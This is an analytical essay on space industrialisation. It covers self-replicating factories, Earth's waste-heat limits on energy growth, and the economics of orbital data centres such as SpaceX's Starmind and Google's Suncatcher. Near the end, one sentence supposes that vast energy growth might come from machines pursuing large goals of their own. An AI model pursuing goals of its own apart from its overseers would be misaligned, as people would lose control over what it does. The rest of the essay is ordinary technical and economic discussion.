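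Spare machines help only against faults that affect one machine at a time, and a population of identical copies would share many faults. In one of Turyshev's examples, two robots can repair each other, and each fails once every five years on average. Cutting the repair time from two days to six hours makes it eight times less likely that both will be out of action at once. But if a shared fault, such as a software error, also disables both once in a thousand years, the improvement shrinks to a factor of 1.36.

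Growth would also slow if the robots often needed human help. If each of the 100,000 robots in the lunar model needed half an hour of help a day, the industry would need over 6,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If the number of robots doubled over the next year, it would need another 6,000.

Travel between asteroids would do little to slow growth at first. A rocky asteroid one kilometre across weighs about a billion tonnes, enough for almost five million of the 220-tonne factories, so the machines could double in number 22 times before they had to leave. This assumes that one asteroid contains everything they need. A factory that needed metal from one asteroid and water from another would repeatedly have to wait for deliveries.

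Crowding would begin much sooner, because the sunlight falling on a one-kilometre asteroid in the middle of the belt could power only about 15 of these factories. The rest would need panels floating nearby. Five million factories would need panels with a combined area about the size of the United Kingdom, arranged so that they did not shade one another.

On a larger body, machines in the middle of a dense settlement would run out of new ground to dig. If the settlement can expand only at its outer edge, and that edge advances at a steady speed, its area grows with the square of time. It would grow 100-fold between its first year and its tenth, compared with 512-fold if it doubled every year, and the gap would widen rapidly after that.

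The Sun sets a more distant limit. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) defines a "Dyson Limit", at which energy demand equals the Sun's entire output and further growth requires other stars. A trillion factories using 1.7 megawatts each would have to double 28 times to reach it, but would exhaust the asteroid belt after 14 doublings.

### When Earth sets the pace

The need for imports can end exponential growth much earlier than any of these limits. If c is an industry's closure by mass, every tonne of growth requires 1 − c tonnes from Earth. If Earth can send S tonnes a year, the industry can add at most S/(1 − c) tonnes a year, however large it becomes.

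Suppose S is 1,000 tonnes, a little more than rockets carried into space in an average year from 1990 to 2010, by Shubov's count. With 99 per cent closure, the industry can add no more than 100,000 tonnes a year. A 100-tonne seed that doubles every year reaches this limit in its eleventh year, when it weighs about 144,000 tonnes. From then on it adds 100,000 tonnes a year, so building a trillion factories would take a billion years. Raising closure to 99.99 per cent allows less than seven more years of exponential growth, and a trillion factories would still take ten million years.

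Breakdowns make this worse, because replacements need imported parts too. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year and nobody can reuse their imported parts, the industry with 99 per cent closure stops growing once it reaches a million tonnes.

Earth could send more each year, but its shipments would have to grow exponentially to keep the industry growing exponentially, which is why Metzger and colleagues want chips to be made on the Moon. Making everything locally could be worthwhile even if it slowed growth considerably. A fully self-sufficient 100-tonne seed that doubled only every five years would overtake the one with 99 per cent closure after about 80 years.

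## When building in space becomes better than building on Earth

Mining companies choose a deposit mainly by what the next tonne will cost, and much less by its total size. Australia digs up more than 900 million tonnes of iron ore a year, even though the asteroid belt contains far more iron. This is probably the strongest objection to the idea that machines will build in space. Even if space has a billion times more metal and energy than Earth, nobody has a reason to fetch them as long as one more tonne of metal or watt of power is cheaper on Earth.

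Better machines would make mining cheaper on Earth too, so they do not answer the objection. Moravec argued convincingly that robots suit space better than people do, but a robot's owner is choosing between an asteroid and a desert on Earth, where the same robot would have roads, spare parts and a power line nearby.

A rich enough owner could build both on Earth and in space. But the steel and machine time that go into a rocket could have gone into another solar farm, so a sensible owner would use the best sites on Earth first and turn to space only when the next site there is better than the next one on Earth.

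### One more watt, one more kilogram

A solar panel in a high orbit gets about 1,361 watts of sunlight per square metre almost all the time. In a sunny desert, nights and slanting light reduce the average to about 260. One square metre in orbit so collects about as much sunlight as five in the desert, and it needs no batteries for the night. If nothing else differed, orbit would be better whenever a panel there cost less than five times as much as one in the desert, including launch and upkeep.

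A space project also takes longer to start producing. Let C be the cost of a panel in the desert with its share of batteries, and let X be the price of the room it takes up, including any harm to the neighbours. If the orbital panel starts work d years later, and the same money could have earned a return of r a year in the meantime, orbit is better when

cost in orbit < 5 × (C + X) ÷ (1 + r)^d

Suppose C is 100, X is zero and the delay is two years. At a return of 10 per cent a year, the orbital panel can cost up to 413. If robots on Earth are doubling their numbers every year, r is 100 per cent and the limit falls to 125. Rapid growth on Earth is a reason to stay there at first, because a two-year delay means missing two doublings. At present launch prices, the desert is much cheaper by this test. An X of 200 would raise the limit from 125 to 375, which could change the result.

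Sunlight in the middle of the asteroid belt is weaker than in a desert, so the 5 in the formula becomes 0.7. Nobody would go there for the light until room closer to the Sun became very expensive.

Whether it is better to mine metal in space or on Earth depends mostly on where the buyer is. *A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining* (2018) compares the two and finds that only materials with a very high value per kilogram are worth considering for delivery to Earth. Platinum is the usual candidate, but the world mines under 200 tonnes of it a year, so one large cargo could depress the price. If doubling the supply halved the price, the whole supply would sell for no more than before.

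Poorer ores on Earth are unlikely to push ordinary mining into space either. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of economic output. If every mineral cost ten times as much to extract, total costs would rise by roughly 9 per cent.

The comparison changes when the buyers are in space, because goods from Earth have to be transported to them too. Metzger (2023), in *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant*, asks whether propellant from the Moon could undercut propellant launched from Earth. The two most important factors in his model are the cost of transporting the machinery and how much propellant it makes relative to its mass. Suppose delivering a tonne of machinery to the Moon costs five times as much as delivering a tonne of propellant from Earth to the customer. A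 machine that makes less than five times its own mass in propellant before it wears out can't compete, even if delivering that propellant to the customer is free.

One of the designs Metzger considers heats icy ground under a tent and collects the vapour. He finds that its output per tonne of machinery is about ten times what it needs to compete, even in low Earth orbit, where propellant from Earth has the shortest journey. He finds strip mining much closer to breaking even. Nobody has run either kind of machine on the Moon, so these results could change a lot. But they suggest that space could become the better place to make things used there long before it becomes the better place to make things used on Earth.

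### Leaving Earth, the Moon and an asteroid

Much of the Moon's advantage comes from its weak gravity. To escape from a body of mass M and radius R, each kilogram needs at least GM/R joules, where G is the gravitational constant. A rocket needs more, because it also has to lift propellant to burn later. The last column below assumes a hydrogen-burning rocket with an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres a second, and allows 1.3 kilometres a second for air resistance and the slow climb from Earth.

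| Starting point | Escape speed | Minimum energy per kg | Rocket mass at lift-off per kg that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 11.2 km/s | 63 million J | 17 kg |
| Moon | 2.4 km/s | 2.8 million J | 1.7 kg |
| Ceres | 0.5 km/s | 130,000 J | 1.1 kg |
| Asteroid 1 km across | 0.5 m/s | 0.14 J | 1.0001 kg |

Lifting a kilogram off the small asteroid and out of its gravity takes about as much energy as raising it one and a half centimetres on Earth, so a person could leave the asteroid by jumping.

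These figures understate the difficulty of sending cargo from an asteroid to somewhere else. An asteroid in the middle of the belt circles the Sun much farther out than Earth does, so its cargo must change speed by about 4.8 kilometres a second just to fall inwards as far as Earth's orbit. That takes about 11 million joules per kilogram, four times as much as escaping from the Moon. The cargo then arrives some 6 kilometres a second faster than Earth is moving and must slow down. A few asteroids with orbits close to Earth's are much easier to reach. The journey doesn't matter for machines that stay in the belt and use what they mine.

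The energy needed to leave Earth is not the main obstacle to building in space. That minimum is about 63 million joules per kilogram, and one of the light commercial panels that Shubov describes, producing about 85 watts per kilogram in Earth orbit, would generate that much in nine days. Even if a real rocket used ten times the minimum, the panel would generate as much energy in under three months. The expensive parts of a launch are the rocket and the labor to build and operate it, and both could become much cheaper if machines did the work.

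The Moon's energy advantage is also smaller than it appears in the table, because refining metal takes energy. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium on Earth uses about 50 million joules of electricity, which brings the minimum for smelting it and escaping Earth to about 113 million. Shubov's simple off-world plant would use 80 million, and escaping the Moon adds 2.8 million, so lunar aluminium needs only about a quarter less energy. Its advantage is much larger over aluminium that leaves Earth on a real rocket, especially if a magnetic track launches the lunar cargo and saves propellant.

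### How much heat Earth can shed

So far, buyers on Earth have little reason to look to space. The best reply to the mining objection is that Earth will eventually run out of cheap sites, and the first serious shortage may be of places to release waste heat.

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as waste heat, which Earth must radiate into space. Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight it intercepts and absorbs the rest. The effect of adding 1 per cent to that is easy to work out:

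- Sunlight absorbed: 0.7 × 1.7 × 10^17 W ≈ 1.2 × 10^17 W
- One per cent of it: 1.2 × 10^15 W, or some 60 times present human energy use
- Rise in radiating temperature: 255 K × (1.01^(1/4) − 1) ≈ 0.6 K

The fourth root appears because a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Earth radiates to space as if it were at 255 kelvin (K), or −18°C. The greenhouse effect keeps the surface warmer, at about 288 K, so the same proportional rise there would be about 0.7 K.

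Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a figure of 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface for today's waste heat, and 2.7 for the greenhouse gases that people have added so far. Sixty-fold economic growth, about six doublings, would raise waste heat to about 2.4 watts per square metre. That would heat the planet nearly as much as those gases do, even if the economy emitted no carbon.

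Waste heat would probably cause more warming than a simple energy balance predicts, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam's energy balance gave a warming of 0.36 K from waste heat for the United States and western Europe in 2100, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 K in detailed climate simulations.

They also consider two more dangerous levels of warming. One modelling study they cite suggests that a rapid rise of about 6 K could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. By their formula, waste heat alone would cause that much warming at about 550 times today's energy use. At a rise of about 42 K, which would take about 4,600 times today's energy use, Earth could begin to lose its water to space.

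Heat would limit fusion power on Earth before fuel ran out. According to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, the deuterium in seawater, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, holds about 1.6 × 10^13 exajoules, enough to meet the world's present energy use for 25 billion years. But the more power the reactors produced, the more new heat they would add to the planet.

### Solar panels and the ground beneath them

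Solar power on the ground is different, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. The panel turns some of it into electricity, which soon becomes heat, often somewhere else. The planet gains heat only if the panel reflects less light than the surface it covers.

Balbi and Lingam derive a formula for how much solar panels heat a planet. If the planet reflects a fraction A of its sunlight and the panels reflect a fraction B, each watt of solar power adds (A − B) ÷ (1 − B) watts of heat. With A at 0.3 and perfectly black panels, that is 0.3 watts, while a reactor adds at least 1 watt of heat for each watt of power.

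The rule assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful power, so real panels can do worse. If bright desert sand reflects 35 per cent of the sunlight and a panel reflects 10 per cent, the panel absorbs an extra quarter of the sunlight. If it also converts a quarter of the sunlight into electricity, it adds one watt of heat for every watt it delivers. Over dark ocean, which reflects less than the panel, the same panel would cool the planet slightly.

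Solar power on Earth is limited mainly by the area available for panels and by what they would cover. Panels with an efficiency of 25 per cent across the entire Sahara would produce about 30 times the world's present energy use. Earth intercepts 9,000 times as much power as people use, but an industry that needed even a hundredth of that power would have to cover several Saharas or a large area of ocean with panels.

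Satellites that collect sunlight and beam the power down would save land but would not avoid the heat limit, because the energy they bring in would otherwise have missed Earth. To avoid that limit, an industry has to both collect and use the power in space.

### Computing as the first to leave

Computing is the obvious candidate for moving to space, since it uses a lot of power and its product weighs nothing. Wiblin and Harris (2024) present this case in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, an interview with the independent researcher. Shulman assumes AI that can do the work of skilled people and control robots well enough to run factories. The number of human workers would then no longer limit growth, and industry would expand until it ran short of room, materials or ways to lose heat.

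Shulman estimates that 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth would supply a million watts per person. If computers became as efficient as the human brain, which uses about 20 watts, this power would run the equivalent of 50,000 brains for each person. Anyone who wanted more, or who wanted to leave the oceans and deserts alone, could move the industries that produce information into space, where he says there is "not much nature to disrupt".

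Even Shulman's lower figure of 5 per cent would be very demanding. At 25 per cent efficiency, solar panels would have to cover more than a third of Earth's surface, which is more than all its land. At 50 per cent, which Shulman thinks future panels could reach, they would still have to cover 18 per cent. Reactors supplying the same power would warm the surface by about 5 K before feedbacks. The pressure to move into space would therefore begin well below Shulman's estimate of what Earth could support.

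*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* gives the most dramatic timeline, calculating that waste heat will raise Earth to the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy demand grows by 15 per cent a year. It says that "building solar collection in space is the obvious next step". Steven Smith, one of its two authors, works at Blue Origin, which would profit from that step.

The 15 per cent is the recent annual growth in electricity use by data centres, which consume about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, but the 67-year figure applies that rate to all the energy people use. Data centres draw only about 50 gigawatts, so at 15 per cent a year their demand would take nearly 70 years to add 1 per cent to Earth's heat. The calculation also starts from Earth's radiating temperature instead of its surface temperature. Correcting this second error brings the boiling date forward by only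 five years, because under exponential growth the date depends far more on the growth rate than on the exact limit.

### How soon automated industry could get there

Growth much faster than 15 per cent would need machines that build more machines on Earth. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. The estimate uses American government tables that show what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and what buildings and equipment each industry holds.

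He replaces human workers with robots and computers, which the economy can make like any other goods. He then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together, using a method von Neumann devised. This is the same kind of calculation as Turyshev's formula for lunar industry, but with 402 industries instead of one. He finds that output would double about once a year, or about every two years if the economy gave up fossil fuels. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months.

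Growth would start slowly, since today's economy has few robots and few machines for making them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double after suitable AI arrives, and two more to double again. If four more doublings followed at one or two years each, energy use would reach about 60 times today's level 10 to 14 years after the AI arrived.

| Energy use compared with today | Surface warming if all of it is new heat | At 2.4% a year | At 15% a year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year |
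|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 times | 0.7 K | 175 years | 28 years | 12 years | 6 years |
| 550 times | 6 K | 266 years | 42 years | 18 years | 9 years |
| 4,600 times | 42 K | 355 years | 56 years | 24 years | 12 years |

The first column of dates uses the average growth of the past 75 years. Its dates are consistent with an older estimate, in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), that waste heat would cause about 3°C of warming within a few hundred years.

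Binder's tables describe an economy that built up its suppliers over decades, but robot makers do not yet have such a supply base. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production now doubles about every three years. Humanoid robots need precision reducers, compact gear units that slow a motor down and increase its turning force. The supply of reducers currently limits production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times present output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand. Binder expects tens of millions of robots a year within a few years of the AI's arrival, so manufacturers would first have to build many new component factories.

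This delay matters less than whether the AI is ever built. Binder says that current systems are not close to doing all the work people do, and his annual doubling applies only once they can. He argues that having some tasks that cannot be automated would limit growth less than it might seem, because people freed from other work could do them. If one task in twenty still needed people, production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of workers. That would still leave the economy below the level at which waste heat adds 1 per cent.

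Demand might also stop growing. Even ten billion people using 100 kilowatts each would add just under that 1 per cent. Binder estimates that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That estimate excludes the new goods and services that cheap production would make possible, which could raise demand much further. But growth to hundreds of times today's energy use would probably require something like an arms race, or machines pursuing large goals of their own.

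### What moves the threshold

Space therefore does eventually become the better place to build, but only above a threshold that differs between products. Propellant for use in space could cross it while Earth's economy is still about its present size. For computing, Earth's limits would begin to matter once energy use had grown somewhere between thirty-fold and a few hundred-fold. Iron for use on Earth may never cross it, because the ground holds so much iron and carrying it from an asteroid would earn little.

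Cheaper rockets would reduce the cost of building in orbit compared with building in a desert, and so would factories on the Moon that made most of their own parts. If launches became cheap enough, computing could move to orbit for the constant sunlight alone, long before Earth ran short of resources.

More efficient machines would raise the limit that heat places on computing on Earth. If computers did a thousand times as much work per joule, a data centre could do a thousand times as much before its heat became a problem. An economy that doubled every year might use up that gain in about ten years, since ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold increase.

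People could also make room for more waste heat on Earth. Removing the greenhouse gases they have added would offset the heat from about 70 times present energy use. Balbi and Lingam mention sunshades in space as another option. To offset 1 per cent more heat, a shade would have to cover at least 1.3 million square kilometres, and at ten grams per square metre it would weigh about 13 million tonnes. Keeping industry on Earth this way would require a large industry in space, although particles in the upper atmosphere could reflect the same amount of light without one.

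The heat limit also pushes industry into space only if owners have to pay for the heat they release. The owner of a reactor gets all the income from one more watt but suffers only a tiny share of the warming, just as the owner of a coal plant does today. Without a tax or a cap, X in the formula stays close to the price of land, and owners would keep building on Earth even after the damage to everyone else outweighed the benefits. A strict cap, however, could push industry off the planet early.

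Competition for territory might start expansion even sooner. Shulman points out that an industry that doubled twelve times in a year would grow 4,096-fold, so a country with a year's lead could occupy most of the asteroids before its rivals arrived. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but he doubts that this would necessarily prevent machines from using it. A government that feared losing the asteroids permanently might send machines to them while additional metal was still much cheaper to get on Earth.

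## Orbital data centres as a present-day case

Companies are already trying to move data centres off Earth for the sake of sunlight. On 30 January 2026, the rocket company SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to a million orbital data centres, which are satellites carrying solar-powered computers. The FCC's notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), quotes SpaceX's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by energy use in 1964, and a civilisation at his second level uses the whole output of its star.

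### The licence and its critics

The FCC gave conditional approval to the plan, which SpaceX calls Starmind, on 25 November 2026. SpaceX had asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines, but the FCC set four. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026), the company told investors in May that it expected to begin launching as early as 2028.

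The satellites will orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up. Near the top of that range, the air is so thin that a dead satellite can stay in orbit for centuries. SpaceX's existing internet satellites, Starlink, mostly burn up in the atmosphere at the end of their lives. For Starmind, SpaceX also wanted the option of moving old satellites into disposal orbits around Earth or into orbit around the Sun. The FCC deferred its decision. According to *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), a Russian news report, the FCC found SpaceX's data insufficient, and the company must apply separately before launching any satellite it does not plan to burn up.

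If each satellite lasts five years, keeping a million in orbit means disposing of about 550 a day. The FCC did not consider how this would affect the atmosphere, because it regards environmental questions as outside its authority, according to KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026).

Amazon, which runs a competing satellite network, called the project a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject it. The astronomers warned that Starmind's satellites would be larger and brighter than Starlink's and visible for more of the night, and that heat from the computers would add to the background glow that infrared telescopes must see through. The FCC was satisfied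 with SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation, but the astronomers complained that the licence does not formally require this, according to IBTimes UK.

Objectors also raised the risk of collisions. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, reports that each Starlink satellite manoeuvres to avoid other objects 35 to 40 times a year. At that rate, a million satellites would make more than one manoeuvre every second. Forethought argues that the risk to each satellite does not grow with the size of the constellation. That seems optimistic, since each satellite would have far more neighbours to avoid, and debris from one collision could cause others.

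### Google, Starcloud and China

Google's plan, Project Suncatcher, is at an earlier stage. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 81 satellites flying 650 kilometres up, all within a kilometre of the central one. Each would carry Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and lasers would link it to neighbours 100 to 200 metres away. The satellites would all take the same time to circle Earth, so gravity would mainly keep them in formation, with little use of fuel. The cluster would stretch and squeeze twice per orbit, then return to its original shape.

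Starcloud, an American start-up, put a 60-kilogram satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in 2025. According to Forethought, it eventually wants to attach computing modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central spine with one huge solar array. Ordinary cables could then connect the chips, but the station would have to be assembled in space. Forethought considers Starcloud's published cost estimates too optimistic.

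China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites by May 2026 and had run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in orbit. The consultancy BCG (2026) reports that China plans a "space cloud" by 2030. These satellites and Starcloud's show that ordinary AI software can run in orbit, but they are too small to help much in estimating what a gigawatt data centre there would cost.

### Sunlight at dawn and dusk

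Google and SpaceX both want to use a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes close to the poles. Earth's bulge at the equator makes the plane of such an orbit turn once a year, so it keeps the same angle to the Sun. If a satellite in this orbit follows the line between day and night, its solar panels can face the Sun nearly all the time.

A solar panel in orbit can get full sunlight for close to 8,766 hours a year, compared with the equivalent of about 1,700 in a sunny desert. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that it produces up to eight times as much energy, but they compare it with a panel at middle latitudes, where there is more cloud and the Sun is lower. Forethought estimates three to five times the output of a panel at a good site on the ground, which is the fairer comparison for a company that can choose where to build.

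Starmind would not get this advantage in every orbit. Some of its satellites will follow orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator and spend about a third of their time in Earth's shadow. Their computers must then stop or run on batteries, which would go through more than 25,000 charging cycles in five years. A solar farm on the ground charges its batteries less often but needs much larger ones, because they have to last through whole nights and cloudy days.

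### How hot the radiator gets

In its reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX lists "radiative cooling" among the attractions of orbit. GAO's *Data Centers in Space* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, warns that space does not cool computers efficiently. Space is cold, but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite must shed all its waste heat as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power a surface radiates:

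P = εσAT⁴

Here A is the radiating area and T is its temperature in kelvin. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The factor ε measures how well the surface radiates on a scale from 0 to 1, and a good coating reaches about 0.9.

According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, each Starmind satellite will have 110 square metres of radiator, set edge-on to the Sun. Both faces radiate, so A is 220 square metres. Solving for the temperature gives:

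- At 120 kilowatts: (120,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10^-8 × 220))^(1/4) ≈ 322 K, or 48°C
- At 250 kilowatts: (250,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10^-8 × 220))^(1/4) ≈ 386 K, or 113°C

Infrared light from Earth would warm the panels by up to about ten degrees more.

Modern AI chips slow down at around 83 to 85°C, and Forethought estimates that the liquid cooling them can be no hotter than 40 to 60°C. At 60°C the radiator would shed about 138 kilowatts, or roughly 120 after allowing for the heat it absorbs from Earth. It can therefore handle 120 kilowatts, with little to spare, but not a steady 250.

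This helps to explain why published power figures for these satellites differ so much. New Atlas's 250 kilowatts is the peak output of the solar array. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives 100 kilowatts for the solar panels of the latest Starlink satellite and 120 kilowatts for a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The array has to be larger than the steady load because solar cells weaken with age. In the tilted orbits, it must also charge the batteries for the time in shadow, so a 250-kilowatt array supplies an average of about 165 kilowatts before losses. A satellite with an array of that size could reasonably run one 120-kilowatt rack continuously.

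Cooling is therefore possible, but the weight of the radiators is disputed. Those on the International Space Station, designed in the 1990s, shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so shedding 120 kilowatts would take over nine tonnes of them. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre panels running at higher temperatures could shed about 175 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to 700 kilograms. NASA has tested promising materials on the ground, but nobody has flown such a radiator at this scale. BCG still ranks cooling and maintenance as main bottlenecks.

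### Radiation, lasers and dead chips

Radiation damages chips gradually and can flip individual bits in a calculation. Google tested both effects by firing a beam of protons at its Trillium TPU. A chip in the planned orbit, behind shielding equivalent to a centimetre of aluminium, would receive about 750 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) over five years. The memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, but no chip failed permanently from its accumulated dose, even at 15,000 rads.

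Bit flips are more troublesome. The tests produced about one undetected error for every 17 rads, or roughly nine per chip per year. If a chip answers one query a second, that spoils about one answer in three million, which most customers wouldn't notice. But training a model keeps thousands of chips working on the same calculation for weeks, and 10,000 chips would produce about ten undetected errors an hour. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs further study.

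Training also requires very fast links between satellites. Google wants about 10 terabits a second, but commercial laser links in space carry at most 0.1 terabits a second. The equipment used in ground data centres is fast enough, but it needs hundreds of times as much light at the receiver as those space links do. A laser beam spreads out and weakens with distance, so Google's design keeps the satellites close together. Its engineers sent 0.8 terabits a second each way across a short gap on a laboratory bench, where they did not have to aim at a moving satellite. Starmind's satellites will fly farther apart, so they are better suited to answering queries than to training large models.

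Repair may be the most expensive problem. When Meta ran 16,384 Nvidia chips together on the ground, it had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, and technicians replaced the broken parts. Chips that fail in orbit are not replaced, so the panels and radiators that served them go to waste. Forethought assumes that 9 per cent of chips fail each year, which leaves 38 per cent dead after five years, and it therefore raises its cost estimate for everything except the chips by 38 per cent.

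That penalty could be too high, because average capacity over the five years would be about 80 per cent, and an operator who accepts a gradual decline would need only about 25 per cent more satellites. It could also be too low, because Meta's 419 failures correspond to 17 per cent a year, about twice Forethought's rate. If every one of those failures disabled a chip in orbit, more than 60 per cent of the chips would have failed after five years.

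### The launch price at which orbit pays

A satellite's launch cost depends on its weight and the price per kilogram, and published estimates of the weight per kilowatt differ by a factor of four. Musk's figure is 10,000 tonnes for a gigawatt of computing, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. Google's calculation, based on Starlink satellites, implies about 20 kilograms per kilowatt if the satellites last five years. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) treats 40 as typical.

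| Satellite weight per kilowatt | Launch cost for 1 GW at $1,500 per kg | At $200 per kg | At $50 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk) | $15 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 20 kg (implied by Google) | $30 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| 40 kg (*Space AI Infrastructure*) | $60 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion |

Musk's figure of about 10 kilograms per kilowatt looks too low. Even Forethought's improved radiators would weigh nearly 6 kilograms per kilowatt, leaving just over 4 for the solar panels, chips, lasers, engines and frame. Forethought's launch scenarios imply a figure of about 40.

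Forethought compares the full cost of a gigawatt over five years on the ground and in orbit. Both need the same chips, at $25.6 billion, so the table shows what remains after subtracting them:

| Where and how | Cost over five years, without chips |
|---|---|
| Ground, on the electricity grid | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, solar panels with gas backup | $11.2 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with batteries | $16.9 billion |
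| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $4.7 billion |

On these figures, orbit becomes competitive when launch costs fall to around $100 per kilogram, compared with about $1,500 today. The last two rows also assume lighter servers, so cheaper launches alone would not be enough. Even at $50 per kilogram, a company would save only about a fifth of its total bill, because chips make up more than two-thirds of it.

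Two higher thresholds, $200 and $250 per kilogram, come from narrower comparisons. Forethought estimates that at $250, solar power in orbit costs no more than reliable off-grid solar power on the ground, but this excludes the rest of the data centre. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google calculate that at $200, launching enough satellites to supply a kilowatt would cost about $810 a year over the satellites' lifetime, excluding the satellites themselves. This is within the $570 to $3,000 a year that American data centres pay for that much power. At current launch prices, the Google estimate rises to about $14,700 a year, according to TechTarget (2026). That implies a launch price of about $3,600 per kilogram, more than twice Forethought's figure for today.

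Other estimates are less favourable to orbit. TechTarget also cites a model by Andrew McCalip of Varda. In July 2026 it put the cost of a gigawatt over five years at $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground. These totals apparently exclude chips, which alone cost more than $15.9 billion in Forethought's model. BCG estimates that orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as the ground today and doubts that it will ever compete on cost. *Space AI Infrastructure* calculates that a competitive satellite could cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build, while the latest published launch price alone is roughly ten times that.

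In all of these estimates, data centres in orbit are currently much more expensive than those on the ground. The estimates differ on how far launch prices and satellite weights will fall, which depends largely on a rocket that SpaceX is still testing.

### Starship's progress

SpaceX designed Starship to be fully reusable. The booster lifts the upper stage, called the Ship, most of the way through the atmosphere and returns, while the Ship continues into orbit. SpaceX had already caught boosters with its launch tower's mechanical arms and reflown some. On 14 November 2026, it caught a Ship for the first time, after 14 orbits, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026). The flight also released 26 Starlink satellites, but the booster aborted its return and exploded over the Gulf, according to Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches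 Starship after launch for the first time* (2026).

Catching a Ship saves little money if its heat shield then needs months of repairs. Forethought estimates that reusing only the booster would bring the cost to about $228 per kilogram. The cost would fall to about $93 if each booster and each Ship flew ten times, and to about $51 if each flew 25 times. SpaceX has flown some of its older Falcon boosters more than 30 times, but they return at much lower speeds than a Ship does.

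SpaceX's customers pay more for a launch than it costs SpaceX. Google's researchers estimate that if each vehicle flies ten times, a launch might cost SpaceX as little as $60 per kilogram, while a customer could pay almost $250 if SpaceX kept its highest estimated profit margin. Orbit could then be cheaper than the ground for SpaceX's own data centres but more expensive for Google's. This price gap also gives SpaceX a reason to start before orbit is profitable, since it could take much of the market while it has the only cheap rocket. SpaceX's enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence about what orbital data centres would cost, and the same caution applies to criticism from Amazon.

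The number of flights is a harder limit than the price. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a 120-kilowatt satellite weighs 4.8 tonnes, so a Starship carrying 150 tonnes could take about 31. To replace a fifth of the constellation every year, SpaceX would need 6,400 flights a year, or more than 17 a day. Even at Musk's lower figure for satellite weight, it would need 1,600. The Federal Aviation Administration currently allows 145 a year. At that rate, SpaceX would miss even the 2035 deadline for 100,000 satellites. It could never have more than about 23,000 of the heavier ones working at once, because after five years every launch would only replace satellites that had worn out.

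Forethought's forecasts therefore range widely. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts of computing during 2031. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts is in orbit by the end of 2030. That would take more than 10,000 flights in a year, which is very unlikely given that no Starship upper stage had flown twice by mid-November 2026. The consultancy Bain & Company expects orbital data centres to begin growing in the early 2030s, which fits Starship's progress better.

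### From Starmind to the Sun's full power

The companies' interest in orbit supports part of the resource argument. Their engineers and investors think nearly constant sunlight is valuable enough to justify serious work on putting computers in orbit. They also want to escape limits on the ground, as Moravec expected automated companies to do. Connecting a new data centre to the American grid can take up to five years. According to an industry count that Forethought cites, local opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion by mid-2025. Patrick Bowen, who runs the company Neurophos, told TechTarget that SpaceX does not have to be cheaper than builders on the ground, only faster.

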